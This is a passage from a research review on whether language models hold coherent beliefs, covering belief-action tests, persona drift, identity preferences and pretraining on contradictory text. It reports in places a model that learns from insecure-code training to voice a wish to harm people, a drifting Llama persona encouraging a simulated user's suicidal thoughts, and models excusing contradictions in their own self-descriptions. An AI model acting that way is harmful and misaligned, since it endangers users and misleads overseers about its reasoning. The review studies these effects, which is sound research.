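An agent that maximises expected value would give the same answer to all three. At a probability of 40%, the bet gains 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average, and failing to screen has an expected loss of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for screening. At 30%, the bet loses 0.1 points on average, and screening has the higher expected loss. In general, a ratio of r to 1 corresponds to a threshold of 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder also used ratios of 4, 9 and 19.

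They then assumed that the model has a single degree of belief z about each case, between 0 and 1, and that its chance of answering yes to question j is given by

logit P(yes to question j) = aⱼ + bⱼ × logit(z),

where logit(x) is the log-odds of x. Each question has its own intercept a and slope b, which are the same for every case. The slope has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. If a is 1.39 and b is 2, for example, the model says yes 20% of the time when z is 0.2, 50% of the time when z is one third, and 80% of the time when z is 0.5. A steeper slope would bring it closer to a sharp threshold at one third. To give z a meaningful scale, Smolin and Wilder required the model's numerical probability reports to equal z on average.

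They estimated the intercepts and slopes on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance measures how often the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. A single stated probability predicted almost as well as all the other answers combined, and provided over 90% of the predictive power for the best models. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not improve the predictions.

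Less capable models scored much lower and were more sensitive to framing. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another framing, which may again reflect caution about risk. The strongest models showed little of this effect and switched from no to yes close to the probability that the instructions implied.

### Beliefs that form during reasoning

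The hidden number for a case depends partly on the reasoning the model writes, not on the weights alone. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without committing to a number, and then sampled five probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variance in the estimates for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written.

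Decisions also varied with the reasoning that came before them. Probability answers predicted decisions better when both came after the same piece of reasoning, but they still had some success when the reasoning differed.

This complicates the earlier results, because both Pal and colleagues and Yamin and colleagues took the probability from one conversation and the decision from another. Suppose one instance reasons its way to a 25% chance of illness and reports it, while another reasons its way to 40% for the same patient and makes a diagnosis. Each instance may be acting on its own belief. But the diagnosis reflects a second estimate, and two imperfect estimates usually predict illness better than one, so the model would fail Yamin and colleagues' first test. Whether that failure is a real mismatch between belief and action depends on whether beliefs belong to the model's weights or to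 individual instances.

### Whether the models improved or the test was easier

The results may conflict because the evidence of mismatch is out of date. Pal and colleagues' strongest models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Smolin and Wilder's included GPT-5.6 Terra. More capable models did better in Smolin and Wilder's tests, which supports this explanation, as does Llama's poor average in Yamin and colleagues' tests.

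Alternatively, Smolin and Wilder's test may be easier to pass. A model might accept the 2:1 bet only when it thinks the event is at least 60% likely. It would then refuse the bet at 50%, giving up an average gain of half a point. But because it accepts at 70% and refuses at 50%, its decisions are in the right order, and the intercept for that question can adjust to the 60% threshold. The model would get an excellent score while repeatedly refusing bets that are favourable by its own probabilities.

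Smolin and Wilder also ran a stricter version that largely meets this objection. It uses the same intercept and slope for all three framings:

logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. They estimated α and β from two framings and predicted decisions in the third, and then did the same across domains. Predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate, while those for weaker models got noticeably worse. The flexible scale therefore explains some of the weaker models' success but little of the strongest models'.

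The tasks still differ in other ways. Smolin and Wilder's models did not have to choose how much to stake or respond to a market forecast that differed from their own, and in four of the decisions the prompt stated the threshold. The two studies also have no models in common. It seems likely that newer models match their decisions to their beliefs better, but measuring how much better would require testing them on the Metaculus bets.

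Smolin and Wilder's cases also involve only one uncertain event and one yes-or-no decision at a time. A model could pass their test while assigning incompatible probabilities to related events. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found that forecasts became less coherent as the logical relationships between events became richer.

For longer tasks, the best evidence comes from Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, who had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze, pick up a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. They used probes to estimate where the model's internal activity placed it in the maze, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. Their belief–action gap is the value that the model lost by making its actual move instead of the best move given its estimated belief:

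gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the actual move).

Over 3,194 moves, the gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The probes located the model less accurately after reasoning than before, so better knowledge of its position does not explain the smaller gap. Okcu and colleagues describe three examples in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way anyway.

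The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap may come from errors in the inferred values. The model also saw the whole maze at each step but no record of its earlier moves, so the experiment does not show whether beliefs and actions stay aligned over a long task.

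### Why the answers might fit together

Smolin and Wilder's result is good evidence that the strongest models are coherent in simple decisions, but pressure to be accurate could have produced it alone. If each of sixteen well-trained doctors who had never met answered a different one of the sixteen questions about the same 500 patients, a single number per patient, roughly the patient's actual risk, would predict their answers well.

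Even if a model's mistakes also agreed, the evidence would be inconclusive, because the mistakes might have a common source. The model might overestimate a patient's risk and also screen that patient unnecessarily, just as all sixteen doctors might if they had learned from the same faulty textbook.

The fit could also come from following instructions. Smolin and Wilder prompt the model to reason before it answers, so it may estimate a probability in its reasoning and then compare it with the threshold. A model that did this well would make decisions that agree with its stated probabilities in any subject where its estimates were reasonably stable. This would also explain why the strongest models are the least affected by framing, since they are better at working out that a 2:1 bet implies a threshold of one third.

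A more revealing experiment would change what a model reports and test whether its decisions change too. Researchers could train a model to report a higher probability of kidney disease for patients with some harmless trait, without training it on screening decisions. If it then began to screen more of those patients, the report and the decision would probably depend on a shared belief. This would not show that any process had detected a contradiction between the two, because the model might simply have used the new belief to make the decision.

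## Beliefs that change with the persona

In most of the tests so far, the model answered in its default role as an assistant. A single instruction can change that role and many of the model's answers. A model that normally says the Earth orbits the Sun will say the opposite if a user asks it to write as Aristotle. Few people would call this a contradictory belief, since an actor can play both an astronomer and a flat-earther without changing her mind. Some researchers think that many contradictions that appear without such an instruction also arise because the model is playing different roles.

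### One model, many speakers

A model can predict how a text continues more easily if it can work out who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what David knows and Linda doesn't, without taking either side.

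The pseudonymous writer Janus developed this idea in the 2022 essay "Simulators", and Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots in terms of role play in 2023. In Beckmann and Butlin's summary of this early view, a pretrained model is an engine that might write as a knowledgeable doctor after one prompt and as a paranoid conspiracy theorist after another. The characters are too numerous and short-lived for any to count as a lasting mind.

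In later accounts by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2025 and by Marks and colleagues in 2026, pretraining teaches the model to simulate many speakers, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. For example, training a model to slip security flaws into code can also make it express a wish to harm people, because malicious programmers do both. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, this wider effect disappears, because a helpful assistant might also write it when asked.

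On this account, two contradictory answers can both be faithful portrayals, as they might be in the vitamin example. Portraying characters convincingly requires each one to be fairly consistent, but it doesn't require them to agree. Any coherence pressure from this source should therefore act within a persona and not between personas.

### What would count against the account

Egan's warning about dividing beliefs too finely also applies to personas. To be testable, the persona account must identify the persona by something other than the disputed answer and predict that cues unrelated to the speaker will not change that answer.

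Some contradictions look hard to explain by a change of persona. Wu and colleagues changed models' answers to an arithmetic problem by adding a remark about tourists, which has little to do with who is answering. Potash found persistent contradictions in questions about the reliability of news sources, where nothing obvious would make a model change persona.

A model can even contradict itself within one reply. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself again. They suspect the model had learned that the assistant it plays is knowledgeable but also says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions.

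Marks and colleagues compare such mistakes to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better, but either way is trying to portray a character. The defence is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, because a contradiction between personas can be explained as faithful portrayal and a contradiction within one persona as clumsy portrayal.

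If a language model had beliefs of its own, separate from those of the characters it plays, some contradictions between its personas would be closer to lies than to portrayals. Some people picture the model as an alien creature, a "shoggoth", that wears the assistant as a mask. Others picture it as an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured coin-toss results that would give the assistant a task it liked, even when the model was writing the user's words, but they don't think this settles the matter.

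### Which answers change with the role

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models two surveys from human psychology. One measures very general beliefs, such as whether the world is safe or dangerous. The other has 42 questions on more specific matters, including authority, human nature and the source of morality. Before each question, the model read one sentence telling it that it was an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to be the tax evader.)

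These roles barely changed the general beliefs but had a larger effect on the specific ones. The philosopher leaned towards a spiritual view of reality and the accountant towards hierarchical authority. The tax evader role changed the most answers. However, a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care did change general beliefs, making the models rate the world as safer and more alive.

Surveys record only what a model says in a role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes to test whether the model's internal activity also changed. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of various periods. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as the view of Darwin's contemporaries that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They also wrote false statements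 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

Prompting alone made the model identify as the character every time, but neither prompting nor training on 300 examples of the character's speech changed the probe's readings much. On a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1, the extra training raised the score for the period's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86.

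Sturgeon and colleagues also put a period belief in the model's mouth and then challenged it by remarking that many experts disagree. After the extra training, the model defended the character's false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements the character would have accepted and under 1% for false ones the character would have rejected. So the model could tell which errors belonged to the character, but it usually abandoned them under mild pressure, often while still speaking in character. Someone who really believed in the aether would presumably have put up more of a fight. The portrayal was fluent but not very faithful, and the model's own knowledge seems to have shown through. (More intensive character training produced firmer commitment, and the training that causes broad misalignment changed the probe's readings much more.)

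Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found something that looks like the opposite. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, and measured

margin = (score of the right answer) − (score of the wrong answer),

added up over all the questions. A positive margin means that the right answers look truer to the probe. They then replayed a conversation in which a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had not written any of it. Afterwards, the margin for questions about chakras was negative, and Gemma's accuracy on them had fallen from 78% to 0%. On general science questions, the margin stayed positive and accuracy only slipped from 99% to 95%.

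In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. We would expect this if Gemma was portraying each side, because a believer persuaded by an argument would not be persuaded back at every turn. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect.

The story may help reconcile the two studies. An instruction to write as Darwin makes the pretence obvious, as a story does, whereas in the chakra conversation the model appears to make the claims itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because the debate about consciousness was also a role play. The teams also used different models and trained their probes differently. A probe may also detect something other than belief. Lampinen and colleagues' first probe reversed as soon as a user announced "opposite day", probably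 because it was partly detecting which answer the model was supposed to give. After they retrained the probe to correct for this, the reversals in long conversations remained, but it could still be tracking what counts as true for the current speaker.

### Drift during a conversation

A model's persona can also change without anyone asking it to. To measure this, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three models as they played 275 roles (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026). The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant, with reviewers and consultants close to it and ghosts and bards far from it.

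Lu and colleagues then had another model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The assistant stayed close to its usual position when it helped with code or writing, but drifted far from it when users worked through emotional problems or pressed it about the nature of AI. In one conversation, Llama encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the model's activity could move along the scale prevented this. In a broader test, the method cut harmful replies to role-based manipulation by nearly 60% with no loss of general ability.

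Where a reply falls on the scale seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message, rather than on drift built up earlier. The content of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before. A practical question might therefore bring the assistant back, although in real conversations the latest message usually depends on the earlier ones. Lu and colleagues did not check whether answers to factual questions changed along with the persona.

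A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin bears more directly on consistency. They used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then adjusted the stored internal activity from its earlier replies by about 15% along Lu and colleagues' scale, leaving the text unchanged, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. Having its earlier claims in the conversation was therefore not enough to keep the model consistent with them. Beckmann and Butlin describe the result as preliminary.

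### Whether the persona is the believer

If beliefs belong to personas, it matters what counts as one. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable character that recurs across conversations, with its own values and traits. They think the assistant qualifies, and perhaps also the malicious character that appears after training on insecure code, and "Aura", Chalmers's name for the conscious being that some users believe they have discovered. A model playing Darwin is still the assistant, so Darwin is not a separate persona, and his belief in the aether does not contradict anything the assistant believes.

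Suppose a model denies being conscious, drifts towards the Aura persona and then insists that it is conscious. If the believer is the instance, it has changed its mind. If each stretch of a conversation in one persona is a separate mind, there are two believers who disagree. The difficulty with the second view is that Aura has access from the start to everything the assistant was representing. Beckmann and Butlin mention Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain. He kept his memories, and people generally regard him as the same person before and after the accident.

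If a persona is instead one mind across all its conversations, that mind could believe both p and not-p. For example, two users might give Aura credible but conflicting news about an event that happened after its training ended. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the mind has branched, and that branches with different evidence can hold different beliefs, just as a person's beliefs differ from one year to the next. This reply works for the news reports but less well for the vitamin example, because owning a shop is not evidence about vitamins. Beckmann and Butlin add that if post-training ever eliminated every persona except the assistant, each model would have a single mind. Defenders of the persona account could then no longer excuse a contradiction between two conversations by assigning the answers to different speakers.

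### Whether models prefer a coherent self

If a consistent character is easier to portray, a model might favour it over one that contradicts itself. Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues tested this in *The Artificial Self* (March 2026). They gave each of 15 models a description of what it is, then asked it to rate how it would feel about switching to each of seven such descriptions. Each model explained its reasoning first. The averages below are on a scale from −2 to 2 and exclude each model's rating of the description it already had.

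| Description of the model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Its trained weights | 0.59 |
| The same description, reworded | 0.58 |
| A stable character | 0.58 |
| A professional role | −0.02 |
| A member of a research programme | −0.81 |
| A list of rules to follow | −0.96 |
| Its trained weights, with contradictions added | −1.72 |

The contradictory version said, for example, that each instance is fully the model and also a completely separate entity. It came last for every model, and five gave it the lowest possible score. Rewording the original made almost no difference, so the models were responding to the content, not just the phrasing. Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a coherent identity gives a model a simpler pattern to predict from.

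However, this was the only contradictory description, and the list also contained the original it came from, which made the added sentences easy to spot. A follow-up experiment corrected both problems by using six coherent descriptions, each with a contradictory counterpart, and never showing a pair together. Five models rated them in 4,200 trials, this time on a scale from 1 to 5.

Every coherent description still scored higher on average than its contradictory counterpart, and this held for each model separately. But when the model had already received a contradictory description, that description usually got the highest average rating. It came first in 36 of the 48 tested combinations of a contradictory starting description and a set of alternatives, and second in the other 12.

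### How the models handled the contradictions

Two of the five models, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, account for much of that result. Both rated their own description highest in all 48 combinations. Two models can decide the average this way even if the other three give a higher rating to switching to another description. For example, if two models rate their own contradictory description 5 and its best rival 3, while the other three rate them 3 and 4, the contradictory description averages 3.8 and the rival 3.6.

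GPT-4o mostly overlooked the contradictions, although it gave contradictory descriptions lower ratings. A search of its 840 answers found only 63 that explicitly mentioned a contradiction. Grok often found contradictions in the alternative descriptions but judged those descriptions against its own. In one trial, it rated its own contradictory description 5 out of 5, called it consistent, and criticised two others for contradicting themselves.

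The more capable models did this less often. GPT-5.2 scored the options on coherence and accuracy, and gave the highest score to a plain statement that it was an AI assistant. It still rated contradictory descriptions higher when they were its own, by about the same margin as the two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes missed the contradictions in its own description while criticizing those in others.

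Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions and often rejected the description because of them. At other times it explained them away. In one answer it argued that the tensions were productive because they reflected real uncertainty about what it was. In another it concluded that someone had planted the contradictory sentences as a test, set them aside and endorsed the rest. The follow-up found no case in which Opus 4.6 made such excuses for a description that was not its own.

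### Reconciliation, good writing or loyalty

Opus 4.6's excuses resemble one of the ways Festinger said people reduce dissonance, which is to add a belief that reconciles two others. They are the best sign in these experiments of a drive to reconcile. But the model had to write its reasons before its ratings, so it would have needed to say something about the flaws even if it already favoured its own description. It also had no opportunity to remove the flaws.

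The low scores for other contradictory descriptions may only show that models can recognise a badly written prompt, which they could do without any pressure to make their own beliefs consistent. Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues matched the descriptions for length and style, which rules out some simpler explanations, but sentences that undermine a description's main point are a flaw in its writing as well as its logic.

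Adherence to the given prompt explains the high self-ratings better than either alternative. The experimenters told each model that its prompt defined its current identity, so a model that preferred that identity was partly following instructions. But in another experiment by Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, models given only a one-line statement that they were an AI assistant preferred to switch identities 84% of the time, while models given almost any detailed, coherent description rated it highly.

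The follow-up reports no error bars, so it is unclear how many of the 36 first places were near-ties. The 48 combinations also reuse the same six contradictory descriptions, which may not be equally contradictory. The preference for coherent descriptions over their counterparts is better supported because all five models showed it.

Researchers could test reconciliation better without asking for ratings. They could give a model a contradictory description, have it work on ordinary tasks, and then ask about each conflicting point in several wordings. If its answers settled on one side of each conflict, and stayed there when the researchers reordered the description's sentences, the model would have done more than excuse the contradiction. Repeating the test with equally distracting but compatible sentences would show whether the contradiction caused the answers to settle.

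## What pretraining on contradictory text rewards

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, on text whose writers often disagreed. Hofweber and colleagues argued that a model that only predicts such text is not obliged to be coherent. Pretraining might make it coherent anyway, and we can partly work out whether it does from the mathematics of prediction.

### The loss treats each context separately

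Pretraining works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted its training text. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard formula, which is a sum over every position in every document:

loss = − Σ log p(actual next token given its context).

A token that the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one that it gave 0.1 adds 2.3.

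The same context can occur many times with different continuations. Let N(c) be the number of times context c occurs, and f(x given c) the share of those times that token x comes next. Grouping the sum by context gives

loss = − Σ over contexts c of N(c) × Σ over tokens x of f(x given c) × log p(x given c).

For any one context, the inner sum splits into two parts:

− Σ f log p = − Σ f log f + Σ f log(f/p).

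The first part of the loss is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals f for every token. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the text's frequencies in each context separately. According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), training should approach this minimum given enough data, an expressive enough model and good optimisation.

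Suppose the training text includes 1,000 leaflets from a health agency and 1,000 adverts from vitamin shops. Each states whether most healthy adults benefit from a daily multivitamin. The answer is no in 90% of the leaflets and yes in 90% of the adverts.

| Model | P(yes) in a leaflet | P(yes) in an advert | Average loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches each kind of document | 10% | 90% | 0.325 |
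| Undecided in both | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| Says no in both | 10% | 10% | 1.204 |

When the training text is contradictory, the model that predicts it best contradicts itself, and a model that confidently gives the same answer everywhere does worst. No term in the loss contains both the probability the model assigns in the leaflet and the one it assigns in the advert, so a conflict between them doesn't increase the loss. The model's answers conflict even if, as the persona account holds, it is just portraying two kinds of author.

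The derivation assumes that a model can fit every context independently. Real models use the same weights for all contexts and constantly process ones that were not in their training text, so there could still be indirect pressure to reconcile contradictory beliefs.

### Documents that hide their source

If nothing distinguished the leaflets from the adverts, and the answer was yes half the time, the best prediction would be a 50% chance of yes. The model's predictions would then be consistent, but it would have no settled answer, and with random sampling some users would still get a yes and others a no.

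Real documents usually give partial clues about their source. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that pretraining text generally has no source labels, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each document's web address before its text during pretraining, and could then steer the model's behaviour by adding a suitable address to a prompt. Labels like these should make it easier for a model to learn a different answer for each source.

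Models can also learn which sources to rely on. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two sets of biographies, written in different styles, with conflicting details. Afterwards the model gave the newspaper-style details a higher probability than the novel-style ones in 63.9% of comparisons, and favoured correctly spelled biographies over misspelled ones in 59.5%. The preference for newspapers was just as strong when the test sentences were written like a novel.

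They suspected that formal text has this advantage because it agrees with other text more often. To test this, they attributed claims about people to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, additional documents supported one group's claims more often than the other's. For the rest, the training data contained only one claim from each group. The model favoured neither group when both had equal support, but when one had more, the model also favoured that group's claims about the people with no additional documents.

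This comes close to coherence pressure, since agreement between documents affected what the model learned about other people. But a newspaper whose claims tend to reappear elsewhere is also more useful for predicting the rest of the text, so relying on it reduces the loss. The model could learn to rely on that newspaper without comparing the two claims about one person.

How often a claim is repeated in training also affects a model's answers. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining models on text in which 50% to 100% of the statements about certain facts were false. More than 55% of the models' answers about those facts changed from right to wrong, with no loss of general performance.

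### Shared weights and limited capacity

Storing a fact once and using it everywhere takes less room in the weights than storing a separate version for each context. A model that is short of room might therefore merge its versions, which would expose any conflict between them.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found that models don't reliably merge equivalent information. They can fail to connect the same fact in English and Swahili, or the same function in two programming languages. In the worst case, they learn a separate copy for each, which uses up capacity and means they need more training data. Training on paired examples did not always help, even though the models learned the pairs easily. If models waste capacity on duplicates of the same information, we can't rely on limited capacity to make them reconcile contradictory beliefs.

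Models can also store both sides of a conflict. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued the pretraining of four small models on invented biographies. 1,000 of the people had two biographies that differed in one detail, such as where the person went to university. Comparison models were trained on only one biography of each person.

GPT-2 XL processes text in 48 layers. Both versions became more certain of an answer through the middle layers, but the version with conflicting biographies became less certain again in the last few. Copying the activity of one late layer from the comparison model changed the answer in 21% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, but in only 14% to 43% when the conflicts were about real facts. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits may store the competing facts, and that the model selects one only as it produces its output.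 *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in a small model trained on arithmetic by truthful and untruthful authors. Both answers were present in the model's internal activity, whichever author it was imitating.

### The reversal curse and later attempts to fix it

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known case of a model failing to connect what it has learned. GPT-3 was trained on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest version supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when the question followed the order of the training sentence, but its accuracy was close to zero when the order was reversed. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from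 the parent only 33% of the time.

The derivation above predicts this, because training on "A is B" adds a term to the loss for predicting B after A but none for predicting A after B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the same explanation. A model contradicts itself if it confidently answers the reversed question with a different name, but not if it simply can't answer. In both cases, the models learned a sentence without learning what it implies, although Berglund and colleagues found that they could easily make the same inference when the sentence was in the context.

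Researchers have since found several partial remedies. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, which supplies the missing term directly. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, instead added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is related to whom. A one-billion-parameter model then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

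Ma and colleagues prove that this works in a simplified one-layer model. Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and the training algorithm tends towards the one that is simplest in a precise mathematical sense. That setting links B back to A only if the training text includes the extra sentences. So a tendency towards simple solutions can produce an inference that no term in the loss rewards, but whether it does may depend on a seemingly irrelevant detail of the training text.

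Even when a remedy works, the model may not have a single belief behind both answers. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in blanks in sentences, so that they sometimes had to predict A from B. One type of model then answered between 60% and 100% of reversed questions on three tests. When A was never one of the blanks, accuracy fell to zero. (The sentences about Alice's name also make A something to predict.)

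Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for a fact and for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a probe found no simple step from one to the other. This suggests that the models had stored the fact and its reverse separately. Their answers agreed because training had taught them both directions, so later training that changed one might not change the other.

### Training on right and wrong answers

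Hofweber and colleagues suggested pretraining a model on text whose coherence researchers control. Krestnikov (2026) did something similar in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the errors were random. In another, every error in a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

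The obvious test is to check whether a model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, but this can mislead. Suppose a model assigns 50% to the right answer and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten possible errors. The right answer beats any single error by 50% to 5%, although the model is only unsure which error to expect. Krestnikov therefore counted every error that could have occurred:

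share = P(right answer) / [P(right answer) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)].

A model that matches the frequencies in the text scores exactly 50%, however many errors are possible.

| Parameters | Right answer's share against random errors | Right answer's share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
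| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

(The two largest models had a newer design and far more problems to learn from, and Krestnikov tested them on problems they had not seen.)

At 86 million parameters, the right answer had a modest advantage over random errors. The simpler test made this advantage look much larger, with the right answer winning 87.4% of comparisons. Small models assign some probability to answers that never occurred, so the smallest models' low scores do not mean that they favoured errors. In a related test where the text contained only right answers, the smallest model gave them just 64.1% of the probability, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model. On a second set of texts, where each problem came with either a right or a wrong answer but not both, the advantage appeared in models with at least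 12 million parameters and reached 59.4%.

The right answer generally had no advantage over one consistent false rule at any model size. The scores slightly below 50% were mostly due to the false solutions being a little shorter, since shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. Krestnikov found the same after replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs. Models trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs gave the true version a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

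When the false answers followed a consistent rule, models favoured whichever system was more common. The smallest model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors had less influence. With four different random errors for every right answer, a model that matched the frequencies would give the right answer a share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%.

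The exception was a different set of problems, in which a false rule added a fixed number to the result of the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. The right answer's share was then 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, even though there was only one possible error. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it is unclear which consistent errors a model will fail to adopt.

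### Errors that a model can predict

Random errors give each problem more possible wrong answers than a single false rule does, and the model can't predict which one it will see. The learnable-selector control separates these two differences. It always scores the right answer against the same set of possible wrong answers, about 17 per problem, and changes only how the training text selects one of them.

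In the main version, the text used a fixed list of ten numbers to add to a product, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which to add. For example, if a 7 means "add 3", the text gives 12 × 7 as 87. In harder versions, the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits. These were the results for a model with 474 million parameters:

| How the text chose the error | Right answer's share |
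|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| By the sum of three digits | 48.8% |
| By a rule too hard for any of the models to learn | 54.8% |

The right answer had an advantage only when the model could not predict the error. The contrast between random and one-digit errors also held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

A share of 43.4% does not show that the model came to favour the false system. The right answer still held 65.1% against the specific error that the digit selected, and the rest of the false probability went to other errors. The model may just have become less confident in the right answer. The random and one-digit versions also contained different problems, so one set may have been easier to learn from.

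These experiments are about coherence as well as truth, because the two solutions to each problem contradict each other. Coherence pressure could have removed the conflict in either direction. A model that adopted the false rule everywhere would score near 0% and be perfectly consistent, and one that rejected it would score near 100%. Scores stayed close to 50% in every repetition, so the models did not settle on either system. (An average of 50% could hide a firm choice on each individual problem, but a model that followed one rule on some problems and the opposite rule on others would still be inconsistent.)

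Pretraining in these experiments discouraged errors that followed no pattern, but not a contradiction between two predictable systems. If this holds for ordinary text, scattered mistakes about vitamins should partly cancel out, while the health agency's view and the vitamin shops' view could both persist. However, the models were far smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims.

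### Whether compression favours coherence

The experiments were based on the idea that training compresses text. A program can use a language model to store text in a smaller file, using −log₂ p bits for a token the model gives probability p. A lower loss therefore means a smaller file. One consistent account of the world is usually shorter than a mix of conflicting accounts, which suggests that a good compressor will become coherent.

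The minimum description length principle makes this more precise. It favours the model that minimises its own length plus the length of the data encoded with its help. For text that contains two systems of answers, the total is

length of both systems + length of the labels that say which system each answer follows + length of the answers, given the labels.

A model has to memorise random errors one by one, whereas a single false rule takes about as much information to encode as the true one. When the training text contains both a true and a false system of rules, even an ideal compressor has to keep both to reproduce the text. Compression can therefore favour a compact system over a set of random errors without removing a contradiction between two compact systems.

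Krestnikov originally claimed that the right answer's advantage grows as the false system becomes more complicated, but has since withdrawn the claim. One experiment replaced a single false rule with several, chosen at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the right answer's win rate in simple comparisons from 47% to 79%, but this apparent gain came from dividing the false probability among more answers. The right answer's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and with ten rules it was 38.7%.

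The other experiment used one false rule with a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers to memorise. At 86 million parameters, the right answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew when it was compared with only the error that appeared in the text. When it was compared with all the errors the rule could have produced, its share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively.

Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models favour consistent errors over right answers and that the advantage over random errors appears at every size. The apparent preference for consistent errors was an effect of length. The remaining results are compatible with compression, since an error that a model can predict needs no separate label, but Krestnikov now treats compression as an interpretation that the experiments did not test.

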